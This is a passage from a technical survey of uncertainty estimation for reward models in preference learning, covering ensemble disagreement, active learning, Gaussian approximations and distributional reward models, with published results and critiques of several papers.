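Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt does not change how well the model fits the preference data. If we add 10 to the third model's scores in the example, they become 13 and 11.5. The model's margin is still 1.5, but the spreads rise to 6.7 for A and 6.2 for B, and the interval for the preference probability runs from almost 0 to almost 1.

Centring the scores removes the arbitrary constants, for example by subtracting each model's average score for the two responses. The centred scores are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for A, and −0.25, −0.5 and −0.75 for B. Each spread is now 0.25, and the formula above gives a margin between 0.5 and 1.5, the same range found from the margins themselves. Subtracting a single constant per model across all prompts may not be enough, because the arbitrary constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

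*RewardUQ* centres scores during training by adding a penalty proportional to $(r_k(x,y_w)+r_k(x,y_l))^2$ to each model's loss. The penalty is zero when the two scores sum to zero, and it does not constrain the difference between them. According to the paper, projects often overlook this step and can end up with large spreads between the models' scores that are unrelated to uncertainty.

### Choosing pairs to label, 2017 to 2022

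Researchers first used reward model ensembles to decide which pairs to label, which is known as active learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots, and asked people to compare the clips on which an ensemble disagreed most. Gleave and Irving report in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) that this reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks, though results varied widely between tasks.

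Gleave and Irving tried the same idea on language models. Needing fewer comparisons would have been valuable there, because 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each would take one person four years of full-time work. They used the summarization project's data, which had 92,858 training pairs of Reddit post summaries.

All members of their ensemble started from one pretrained language model, a 417-million-parameter version of DeepMind's Gopher. For each member, the researchers replaced the last layer with a different random one that outputs a score. They also gave every training pair a random weight of either 2 or 0, so each member learned from about half of the pairs. They fine-tuned the whole network, so these differences between members could spread to every layer.

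The ensemble could request 4,096 labels. At each step, the researchers drew 16 pairs at random and revealed the label of the one that seemed most informative. They compared several rules for choosing it:

- the pair with a predicted probability closest to 0.50
- the pair on which the members' probabilities had the greatest variance
- the pair that a randomly chosen member scored highest, a method called Thompson sampling

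Over five runs, none of these rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than labelling pairs at random. The 0.50 rule failed because it favours near ties, whose labels are mostly noise. Selecting pairs by disagreement between ensemble members should have avoided that problem.

To examine the disagreement directly, the researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn at random from those probabilities. Since they knew the true probability for every pair, they could compare each ensemble's error with the variance among its members. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement accounted for only about 13% of the variation in error.

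The ensemble's average probabilities, by contrast, were well calibrated. When it gave a response a 70% chance of winning, people preferred that response about 70% of the time. An ensemble can therefore be well calibrated on average even if disagreement among its members doesn't show which individual predictions are wrong.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained network. Fine-tuning needs few labels because it keeps most of what that network has learned, but this also limits how far the members can diverge. They suggested pretraining several separate models, but did not test the idea. Extrapolating from their results, they thought an ensemble of thousands might also be adequate. They had studied only summaries, where choosing pairs at random may be hard to beat if most pairs are about equally informative. That would explain why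 active learning failed, but not why the ensemble's uncertainty correlated only weakly with error.

### Avoiding redundant labels

Melo and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2024. Labelling teams collect labels in large batches because retraining the models after every label would take too long. If a team picks only the pairs the models disagree on most, many of them may be variations on the same difficult case, and labelling one would have resolved much of the uncertainty about the others.

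Their method, BAL-PM, adds a reward for variety. It chooses the pair with the highest value of

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p) - \tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_k H(p_k)}_{\text{disagreement}} \;+\; \eta\,\underbrace{\Big[\log D(x) - \tfrac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big]}_{\text{variety}}$$

The disagreement term is the epistemic uncertainty defined earlier, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two terms. For the variety term, BAL-PM represents each prompt by an embedding of length $d$. $D(x)$ is twice the distance from prompt $x$ to one of its nearest neighbours, such as the third-nearest, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ counts the prompts within that neighbourhood that are already labelled or in the batch, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. Adding a prompt to the batch immediately lowers the variety term for similar prompts, while the disagreement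 term stays fixed until the batch is complete and the ensemble has been retrained.

On the same Reddit data, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to fit people's preferences equally well. On summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data, it needed 68% fewer. Disagreement alone did not help on the Reddit data but did on the news articles.

The Reddit pairs had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so repetition was a risk. When the method used disagreement alone, about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. With BAL-PM, nearly all were distinct for most of the experiment. The ensemble members were small networks on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. With base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM still saved 31 to 33% of the labels and disagreement alone still saved none. The small size of Gleave and Irving's models therefore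 probably wasn't the main reason for their result.

Redundancy can't explain everything, because Gleave and Irving found a weak correlation between disagreement and error in a test that did not use disagreement to choose pairs. For a developer who wants to clean an existing dataset, redundancy matters less than in active learning, since flagging ten similar pairs does no harm if all ten are bad. But a weak correlation between disagreement and error is just as much of a problem.

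### Ten reward models on one network

In *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), ten reward models gave widely varying scores to an answer that correctly named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster as the creators of Superman. On test questions from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred response ranged from 3 to 14. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, and a 2-point change in the margin between two responses' scores multiplies the odds of a preference by 7.4.

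The ten reward models shared everything except their final linear heads, although the paper describes them as independently trained. The researchers first trained a complete reward model, based on Google's small Gemma-2B model, on about 50,000 pairs. They then added nine more linear heads, froze the rest of the network, and trained only the ten heads. Each head computes a score as a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers in the network's final embedding, so the ten heads have 20,480 weights in total.

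This design takes much less space and training time than a full ensemble. Ten separate models would have taken up about 90 GB, compared with 9.34 GB for one network with ten heads. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), training the first model took 51 hours and training the heads took 7.

The variances of 3 to 14 come from raw scores, so arbitrary constants may have inflated them. To check, the researchers computed the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores. This variance was also substantial, so constants were not the only cause, but the researchers published it only as histograms.

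It is also unclear how much of the spread among the ten heads reflects a lack of data. Fitting a linear head to preference pairs is logistic regression, which has a single best solution unless the features separate the labels perfectly or the data leave some combination of features untested. All ten heads learned from the same pairs, so with enough training they would have converged on nearly the same weights. But they were trained for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate, so much of their disagreement probably came from their random starting weights.

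Random starting weights can nevertheless be useful. *RewardUQ* trains its ensembles with a penalty that pulls each head towards its own starting weights. The heads still agree on any weight that the data determine, but each keeps its own starting value for a weight the data don't affect, so the heads disagree about responses that depend on that weight.

The 2025 paper offers some evidence that the spread between heads is useful. Banerjee and colleagues tuned GPT-2 with reinforcement learning 80 times in the standard way and 80 times with a stronger penalty on changes where the heads disagreed. A larger reward model then judged the results. Of the models tuned in the standard way, 29% did worse than the original GPT-2, compared with 5% of those tuned with the stronger penalty. The average quality of the two groups did not differ significantly.

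### LoRA adapters and dropout

Small heads are one of several ways to avoid the cost of training and storing many complete models.

| Method | What varies | Passes through the network per response |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | all weights | one per member |
| Several small heads | the weights after the embedding | one |
| LoRA adapters | small additions to the network's layers | one per member |
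| Dropout | which internal values are set to zero | one per sample, or one in total if only the last layer uses dropout |
| Gaussian approximation | the weights of one linear head, by formula | one |

A LoRA adapter is a small set of added weights that a developer trains in place of the whole network. For a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the adapter might consist of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, whose product the network adds to the original weights. The two smaller matrices have 131,072 entries in total, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Unlike heads that share one embedding, the adapters in an ensemble can differ in how they represent a response as well as in how they score it. They still start from the same pretrained network, so Gleave and Irving's concern about similarity applies to them too.

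Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. Developers normally use it only during training, to prevent overfitting. If they leave it on afterwards, each pass through the network gives a slightly different result, and they can treat these results as the outputs of an ensemble without any extra training.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* (UPO), used dropout to filter the pairs that a language model generates for its own training. The language model generates at least four responses to each new prompt, and a reward model ranks them. UPO pairs every response in the top half of the ranking with every response in the bottom half. A separate classifier then takes the prompt and both responses and estimates the probability that the higher-ranked response is better. The classifier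 runs ten times with dropout on, and UPO measures the disagreement among the ten probabilities with the same formula as BAL-PM. Pairs with less disagreement are more likely to enter the next round of DPO.

Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, achieved a win rate of 13.0% against GPT-4 when trained with UPO. The test was AlpacaEval 2.0, which covers general instructions and also uses GPT-4 as the judge. The win rate was 10.8% without the uncertainty filter and 9.1% with ordinary DPO. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a Qwen2 model solved 55.8% before this self-training. Accuracy rose to 56.3% with the filter and fell to 54.7% without it, which suggests that the unfiltered pairs did harm. However, the version without the filter trained on all the generated pairs, so the comparison is weakened by a difference in the amount of data.

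Wang and colleagues tested the uncertainty filter more directly on three sets of 200 pairs with reference labels. They compared it with choosing pairs at random, pairing the highest-reward response with a random lower-reward one, and choosing the pair with the largest reward margin. They report that the filter reduced the share of wrong labels "by more than 20%, 10%, and 3%, respectively", but do not make clear whether these figures correspond to the three alternative methods or the three datasets. Two of the sets relied on GPT-4, either for the labels or for a response that the researchers assumed was better, so agreement with human judgments could differ.

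UPO also softens the labels of doubtful pairs by giving some weight to the opposite preference. In the published formula, this weight is always above one half, which would train the model against every label. The formula presumably contains a mistake, so it is worth checking before implementation.

### A Gaussian approximation around one linear head

A single linear head can provide a spread without any sampling. Its score is $r(x,y) = \theta^{\top}z$, where $z$ is the embedding of the prompt and response and $\theta$ contains the weights. Let $d_k = z_k^{+} - z_k^{-}$ be the embedding of the chosen response in pair $k$ minus that of the rejected one. Before seeing any data, the method assumes that the weights follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. The best weights $\hat\theta$ then minimise

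$$J(\theta) = -\sum_k \log\sigma(\theta^{\top}d_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\theta^{\top}\theta$$

Differentiating twice, with $p_k = \sigma(\theta^{\top}d_k)$, gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It is the information matrix for feature-based scores, described earlier, plus a term from the initial assumption about the weights:

$$H = \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)\,d_k d_k^{\top} + \lambda I$$

Near its minimum $\hat\theta$, $J$ is approximately a parabola with curvature $H$. The probability of the weights given the data is proportional to $e^{-J}$, and the exponential of a downward parabola has the shape of a normal distribution. The weights therefore have approximately a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. This is the Laplace approximation. Under it, the margin for a pair with embedding difference $d$ has variance $d^{\top}H^{-1}d$.

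The Hessian contains the comparison graph. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one row for each response's embedding, and let $B$ be a matrix with one row for each pair, which has 1 in the column of the chosen response, −1 in the column of the rejected one and 0 elsewhere. The rows of $BZ$ are then the differences $d_k$. If $W$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $p_k(1-p_k)$, the Hessian becomes

$$H = (BZ)^{\top}W(BZ) + \lambda I = Z^{\top}\big(B^{\top}WB\big)Z + \lambda I = Z^{\top}LZ + \lambda I$$

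The last step holds because $B^{\top}WB$ is the weighted graph Laplacian $L$ of the comparison graph.

For 60,000 isolated pairs, $L$ has 120,000 rows and columns, or 14.4 billion entries, although nearly all are zero. With embeddings of length 2,048, $H$ has 4.2 million entries however many pairs the dataset contains, so a computer can invert it easily. Shared features also let the labels of some pairs reduce the uncertainty about other pairs that have no responses in common with them, as in the earlier example of conciseness.

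*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out the factor $p_k(1-p_k)$. Each new label then adds one term to the matrix, which no longer has to be recalculated whenever the weights change. But the factor is never more than 0.25, so leaving it out overstates the information from each label at least fourfold, and 21-fold for a pair with a predicted probability of 0.95. A larger $\kappa$ can compensate for a uniform overstatement, but not for one that differs between pairs.

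*RewardUQ* also computes the uncertainty of each response separately, as $\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z}$. Any feature that all responses share adds to this figure, even though it cancels in every comparison. The variance of the margin, $d^{\top}H^{-1}d$, excludes shared features.

The Gaussian approximation and dropout can give opposite answers about unfamiliar responses. If the training pairs never differed in some feature, the best weight for it is zero, because only the penalty affects it. The Gaussian approximation then assigns that weight its full initial variance of $1/\lambda$. For dropout on the embedding, with a share $q$ of the values set to zero and the rest scaled up to compensate, the variance of the margin is

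$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i \theta_i^2 d_i^2$$

where $\theta_i$ and $d_i$ are the entries of $\theta$ and $d$. A weight of zero adds nothing to this sum, so dropout shows no uncertainty about the untested feature. Dropout in a deep network is more complicated, but Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, also cite evidence that it approximates the true uncertainty poorly.

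The Gaussian approximation can also miss uncertainty, because it treats the embedding as correct. If two responses differ only in a factual error that the embedding doesn't capture, then $d$ is zero, and so is the estimated uncertainty.

Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF extends the Gaussian idea beyond the last layer. It lets all the network's weights change, but only along 200 directions, which it finds from an initial period of ordinary training. It then keeps a Gaussian distribution over the position along those directions and updates it after each label with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm used to track objects from noisy measurements. The filter needs only the newest label, so it does not have to reprocess the old ones.

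In 12 simulated control tasks with 60 simulated labels each, PreferenceEKF predicted preferences at least as well as an ensemble of five models and ran about five times as fast. The reward models were tiny, with two layers of 64 units. When the researchers used labels from crowdsourced human annotators, none of the methods they compared predicted the labels well. They say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models as large as language models.

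### What disagreement misses

If a coin lands heads 51% of the time and ten models are trained on enough tosses to learn this, all ten will give heads a probability of 0.51. The models agree exactly, although the next toss is almost completely unpredictable. If each model output only the likelier side, all ten would output heads.

An ambiguous pair can look certain in the same way. If 51% of people prefer response A and every member of an ensemble has learned this, each member's margin is 0.04 and the spread is zero. UPO's filter would treat the pair as highly reliable. Ten probabilities of 0.51 give a disagreement of 0 bits, as do ten of 0.99, so both pairs get the maximum chance of selection.

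The average probability does distinguish the two cases. Its entropy is 0.9997 bits at 0.51 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. A developer can find ambiguous pairs by looking for average probabilities near 0.50 with little disagreement between members. If the average is near 0.50 but the members disagree strongly, the pair may have a clear winner that they haven't learned to recognise.

Disagreement among ensemble members can't identify a wrong label by itself, because swapping "chosen" and "rejected" changes the sign of every margin but not the spread. A strongly negative average margin does suggest that a label is wrong. If all ten members give the chosen response a probability of 0.05, the label is probably wrong, unless the members share a bias.

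This check works less well on the ensemble's own training data, because the members may have learned the wrong label. Gleave and Irving sampled the data so that each pair had a weight of zero for about half of the members. A developer could average only those members' margins to get a prediction that the pair's label did not influence.

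## Reward models that predict disagreement, since 2023

The reward models in an ensemble can all rank two responses the same way even when people disagree about which is better. Since 2023, researchers have tried to train single reward models to predict this disagreement directly. These models output a distribution of possible scores for each response, and a wide distribution means people are likely to disagree about the response.

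### How a model learns a spread

The simplest version outputs a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $s$ for each response, which together define a normal distribution. It treats a comparison as a random draw from each distribution, and the response with the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent, the chance that response 1 wins is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{S}\right), \qquad S = \sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$$

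where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. Training minimises minus the logarithm of the probability of each observed label, as for an ordinary reward model.

Conflicting labels increase the spread. Suppose the means differ by 1 and $S$ is 1, so the model gives response 1 an 84% chance of being preferred. For a label that favours response 1, the slope of the loss with respect to $S$ is 0.29, so training narrows the distributions. For a label that favours response 2, the slope is −1.53, so training widens them. The two effects cancel when 84% of labels favour response 1. If only 69% do and the means stay fixed, $S$ grows to 2.

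Two responses can have the same mean but different spreads. Let responses A and B both have a mean of 0, with a spread of 0.5 for A and 2 for B. Responses C and D have means of 1 and −1, and both have a spread of 0.5.

| | Chance of beating C | Chance of beating D |
|---|---|---|
| A (spread 0.5) | 8% | 92% |
| B (spread 2) | 31% | 69% |

A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other. An ordinary reward model that scored them equally would have to give them identical chances against C and D. But B's results are closer to even than A's against both the better and the worse response, which shows that B has the larger spread. In ordinary data each response appears in only one comparison, so the model has to infer this pattern from responses with similar text.

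### Labels with a hidden criterion

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced this approach for language models in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity or instructions. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. For example, if most users of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out grants for low-income students, the reward model will give low rankings to answers that mention these grants, however much the other users would gain from them.

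To test whether a model can detect hidden context, the researchers used Anthropic's preference data, in which half the labels record which response was more helpful and half which was more harmless. They trained on both halves without telling the model which criterion applied. They computed $r^2$, the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means. With normal distributions, $r^2$ was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the mixture.

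A categorical version of the model, which assigns a probability to each of several fixed score values, gave $r^2$ values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The mixture again had the lowest value, but $r^2$ depends heavily on the type of distribution, as the gap between 0.89 and 0.63 for the same labels shows.

The two criteria conflict most on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One was a request for a Wikipedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The model gave the article a higher mean score than a refusal, but also a larger spread. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of their score distributions instead of the mean put the refusal first. For a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is $\mu - 2.33s$, which gives −1.2 for A and −4.7 for B in the earlier example.

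| Reward model | Prefers the jailbroken response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

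Ranking by the 1st percentile instead of the mean reduced the jailbreak rate considerably, so the distributional models must have predicted larger spreads for many jailbroken responses. Part of the reduction only offset the higher jailbreak rates these models had when ranking by the mean. The experiment also combined two sharply opposed criteria in equal amounts, and disagreement between ordinary labellers is usually subtler.

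### Learning a spread from ratings

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained URM on ratings of single responses instead of pairs. For each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, URM outputs a mean and a spread. The sum of the attributes' variances is meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty. URME is an ensemble of three URMs trained with different random seeds. The largest difference between their scores is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

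The researchers tried two losses. For a rating $R$, the likelihood loss is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2s^2} + \log s$$

If half the ratings of similar responses are 1 and half are 5, this loss is lowest at a mean of 3 and a spread of 2, so the spread matches the disagreement. The regression loss instead draws a random score from the distribution and squares its distance from the rating. On average, this equals

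$$(\mu - R)^2 + s^2$$

which is lowest when the spread is zero, however much the ratings conflict. Any spread that remains after training is therefore not an estimate of disagreement.

The regression version scored best on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. Starting from one existing reward model, it scored 92.9, against 92.0 for a version with no spread and 91.7 for the likelihood version. Starting from a weaker model, the same versions scored 89.9, 88.3 and 87.6. The likelihood version, whose spread should reflect disagreement, was the least accurate in both cases. The training data came from HelpSteer2, whose first release contained only merged ratings. If URM used that release, averaging had already removed much of the disagreement between labellers.

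The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) returns to pairwise comparisons and predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The paper interprets a wide distribution as a sign of uncertainty and one with two peaks as a sign that annotators disagree. It reports accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but its four benchmarks measure how often a model picks the better response, not how well it recognises disagreement.

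The 2026 model's treatment of ties also makes the spread of its scores hard to interpret. Siththaranjan and colleagues count equal scores as half a win for each response, so two equally good responses can both have a score of 5 with certainty. The 2026 model counts equal scores as a win for neither, so those same scores would give either label a probability of zero. If labels for the pair are evenly split, one of the best solutions gives response A a score of 5 and response B an even chance of 1 or 9, and swapping the two distributions fits just as well. B's distribution can therefore have two peaks even if nobody disagrees about B in particular.

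### Noise or a small difference?

All models that learn a spread from pairs share the ambiguity described earlier for labeller reliability. A mean difference of 1 with $S = 2$ gives a preference probability of 69%, and so does a difference of 0.5 with $S = 1$. Even a thousand labels for the same pair would not distinguish these cases, because the labels can only be used to estimate that probability.

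Repeated labels are still useful because they distinguish a pair of responses that divides people from one with a clear winner. A few labels per pair may not be enough, though, because when opinion is evenly split, four labels will all agree for about one pair in eight, and three labels for about one in four.

Preference strengths add information about the spread. Zhang and colleagues treat a score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 in either direction as a strong preference. For a pair of responses with an average difference of zero and a spread of $S = 0.3$, about 90% of judgments are ties and almost none are strong. For a pair with the same average but $S = 3$, only 13% are ties and 62% are strong, half of them in each direction. If labellers could only choose a winner, both pairs would produce an even split. Recording strengths distinguishes the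 near tie from the real disagreement, provided that labellers use the categories in roughly the same way.

### Estimating how reliable labellers are

Knowing who gave each label also helps. Earlier models estimate a separate reliability for each labeller, whereas Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate it from labellers' personal traits. Their model multiplies the margin by a reliability $\rho$:

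$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\rho(t)\,[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)]\big), \qquad \rho(t) = \psi_0(t) + \gamma^{\top}\psi(t)$$

Here $t$ describes the labeller, $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known features of that description, and $\gamma$ contains the weights to learn. A labeller with reliability near zero chooses almost at random, and one with negative reliability tends to choose the worse response. The weight of $\psi_0$ is fixed at 1, which sets the scale. Otherwise, doubling all reliabilities and halving all rewards would give the same predictions. The gradient formulas printed with the algorithm omit $\psi_0$, presumably by mistake.

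The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding $z$. The algorithm alternates between updating the reward weights $\theta$ and the reliability weights $\gamma$. The 95% interval for a reward is then

$$\hat r(x,y) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{z^{\top}Vz}{n}}, \qquad V = \big(I_{\theta\theta} - I_{\theta\gamma}\,I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}\,I_{\gamma\theta}\big)^{-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and the $I$ terms are blocks of the information matrix for $\theta$ and $\gamma$. The subtracted term widens the interval to allow for errors in the estimated reliabilities. In simulations with three reward weights, the intervals contained the true reward 91.7 to 94.3% of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95% of the time with 600.

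Liu and colleagues then built 42,306 pairs from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 annotators from 75 countries. Estimated reliability was 0.28 above the baseline group for annotators aged 55 to 64, 0.20 above it for those somewhat familiar with language models, and only 0.01 above it for those fluent in English.

These estimates are questionable. The model has one reward function for everyone, so people with unusual but consistent tastes will appear unreliable. The published intervals are also very narrow, at 0.277 to 0.289 for the older group. Their calculation assumes that all comparisons are independent, although each annotator contributed about 28 on average.

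The intervals for the difference between two rewards, however, are probably too wide. In one example, two film reviews had rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.138 to 1.183. In another, two answers to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe had rewards of 1.445 and −0.101, and the interval ran from 0.384 to 2.708. Both intervals are 2.32 wide, even though the texts have little in common. The method adds the variances of the two rewards as if their errors were independent, but both rewards depend on the same estimated weights. Calculating the variance of the difference directly would leave out the errors that the two rewards share, as with the Gaussian approximation.

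In the cocktail example, the answer with the significantly higher reward gave a recipe for a tequila variation. The other answer used vodka, as requested, but went on to invent messages. Such an interval covers error in the estimated weights, but it can't show whether the reward function values the right things.

Liu and colleagues also used the lower end of the interval to choose the best of up to 128 responses. In 17 of 20 comparisons, a separate reward model scored the chosen responses higher than those chosen without using uncertainty. For the basic version of the method, the gains were 0.7 to 2.2%.

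### A noise scale for each prompt

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, assign noise to the prompt instead of the response or the labeller. Their method, UNM-DPO, builds on DPO. It uses labels with a strength $k$ from 1 to 3 and asks for a larger margin when the preference is stronger. It also learns a noise scale $q(x)$ for each prompt. With $m_\theta$ for the DPO margin, the two versions of the objective replace $m_\theta$ in the DPO loss with

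$$\text{advantage-only: } \frac{m_\theta}{q(x)} - k \qquad\qquad \text{whole-residual: } \frac{m_\theta - k}{q(x)}$$

For a pair with strength 2 and a margin of 3, both expressions equal 1 when the scale is 1, and the loss is 0.31. With a scale of 2, the advantage-only expression falls to −0.5 and its loss rises to 0.97, because the expression now reaches zero at a margin of 4. The whole-residual expression is 0.5, with a loss of 0.47. Its target margin is still 2, but the gradient there is half as large, so noisy prompts have less influence on training.

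To learn the scale, the researchers split the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups. They measure $m_\theta - k$ for each pair with the model that did not train on its prompt. A small network then predicts a scale between 0.5 and 2 from an embedding of the prompt. If the margin falls short of the target by 2, raising the scale from 1 to 2 reduces the loss from 2.13 to 1.31. Prompts on which the auxiliary models' margins repeatedly fall short therefore tend to get a high scale. Either noisy labels or a difficult task could cause these shortfalls.

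#### When the data determine the scale

Khorasani and colleagues prove that the whole-residual expressions for one prompt determine that prompt's scale unless each response can be assigned a number $h$ such that, in every comparison, $k$ equals the chosen response's $h$ minus the rejected response's $h$. If such numbers exist, a change in the rewards can offset any change in the scale.

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, with strengths 1, 1 and 2. The numbers 2, 1 and 0 reproduce these strengths, so the scale remains unknown. If all three strengths are 1, no such numbers exist, because the gap between A and C would have to be 2. Writing $g$ for the whole-residual expression of each pair, the rewards now cancel and leave

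$$g_{AB} + g_{BC} - g_{AC} = -\frac{1+1-1}{q} = -\frac{1}{q}$$

A total of −0.5 would mean a scale of 2. In a comparison graph, the strengths around at least one cycle must not cancel. A prompt with only one labelled pair has no cycle, so it cannot meet this condition.

Almost no real prompts meet this condition. Excluding pairs of identical responses, Khorasani and colleagues found that it held for none of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 and 12 of the 22,756 training prompts in its successor, HelpSteer3. The theorem also assumes exact values of $g$, which labels don't provide even for those 12 prompts. The scale therefore has to come from patterns across prompts.

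Variation in the fitted scale is also weak evidence that noise varies. If two prompts both exceed their targets by 0.55, raising one scale and lowering the other can improve the fitting objective, even though nothing distinguishes the prompts. Prompts with more variable response lengths can get higher scales. To remove the effect of length, the researchers added a version that divides each response's log-probability ratio by the response's length.

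#### Results

The main experiments trained Llama models on HelpSteer3 and used a separate reward model to compare their responses with those of a model trained with DPO. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model on 800 prompts:

| Method | Win rate against DPO | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strength margins, scale fixed at 1 | 54.8% | 51.4 to 58.2% |
| Advantage-only | 53.3% | 49.9 to 56.7% |
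| Whole-residual | 55.8% | 52.4 to 59.2% |
| Length-normalised, scale fixed at 1 | 56.6% | 53.1 to 60.0% |
| Length-normalised whole-residual | 65.3% | 62.0 to 68.6% |

Without length normalisation, the learned scale made little difference at this size. With normalisation, the model with a learned scale won 57.7% of direct comparisons against the one with a fixed scale. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, their length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were 21.6% and 17.8%, respectively. Each model came from a single training run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

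A scale can apparently help training without predicting annotator disagreement, so a better language model doesn't prove that the scale measures noise. In another experiment, the researchers trained a scale directly on how much HelpSteer3's annotators differed on each pair. Its predictions for new prompts had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual differences, or 0.027 when the network also received the responses. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with the prompt-based scale still won 54.4% of comparisons against DPO. The standard whole-residual version won 55.9%, and the version with strength margins and a fixed scale won 50.6%. The intervals for these win rates overlap.

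HelpSteer3 may contain little disagreement to predict. The researchers hid one annotator's label on pairs where all the others preferred the same response. The hidden label agreed with them 96.4% of the time when their average preference was weak and 100% of the time when it was moderate or strong, so preference strength is informative about reliability. But these rates are higher than independent errors would produce. If annotators each had a 17% error rate, which corresponds to the usual 72% agreement, one would match two others who agreed only about 80% of the time. The released labels may therefore already have been somewhat selected for consistency.

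### Do the predictions match real disagreement?

Zhang and colleagues used individual labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to test whether reward models can predict disagreement. MultiPref has four labels per pair, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models and used AUROC to measure how well each one separated divisive pairs, where labellers strongly preferred opposite responses, from pairs on which labellers agreed. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen divisive pair gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair on which labellers agreed, so guessing gives 0.50. For the Bradley-Terry models, a smaller margin between the two responses' rewards counted as a prediction of more disagreement.

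| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Normal distribution, loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Normal distribution, all labels with strengths | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Distribution over ratings from 1 to 5 | – | 0.65 |

In theory, a Bradley-Terry margin should be near zero when labels are divided. Here the margin predicted disagreement no better than guessing, even when the model was trained on every individual label. Two larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. One possible reason is that the two responses in a divisive pair often differ conspicuously, for example in length or in whether they refuse, and the model has learned to strongly prefer one side.

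The loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues slightly improved detection of disagreement but reduced accuracy at picking the preferred response to 53% on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 65 to 68% for the Bradley-Terry models. Adding preference strengths and ties restored accuracy. The best detector used the full set of ratings, but it still ranked a pair that annotators agreed on above a divisive one about a third of the time. Some of those mistakes may come from the test, since three to five labels can match by chance on a pair that divides people.

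AI judges did not detect disagreement either. On MultiPref, a judge that was allowed to declare ties picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they clearly preferred one response (73.1%).

The best detector may still be useful for finding extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 ranked most divisive. For 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and 8 were ambiguous. How much the ranking helped depends on how common such prompts are in the rest of the benchmark.

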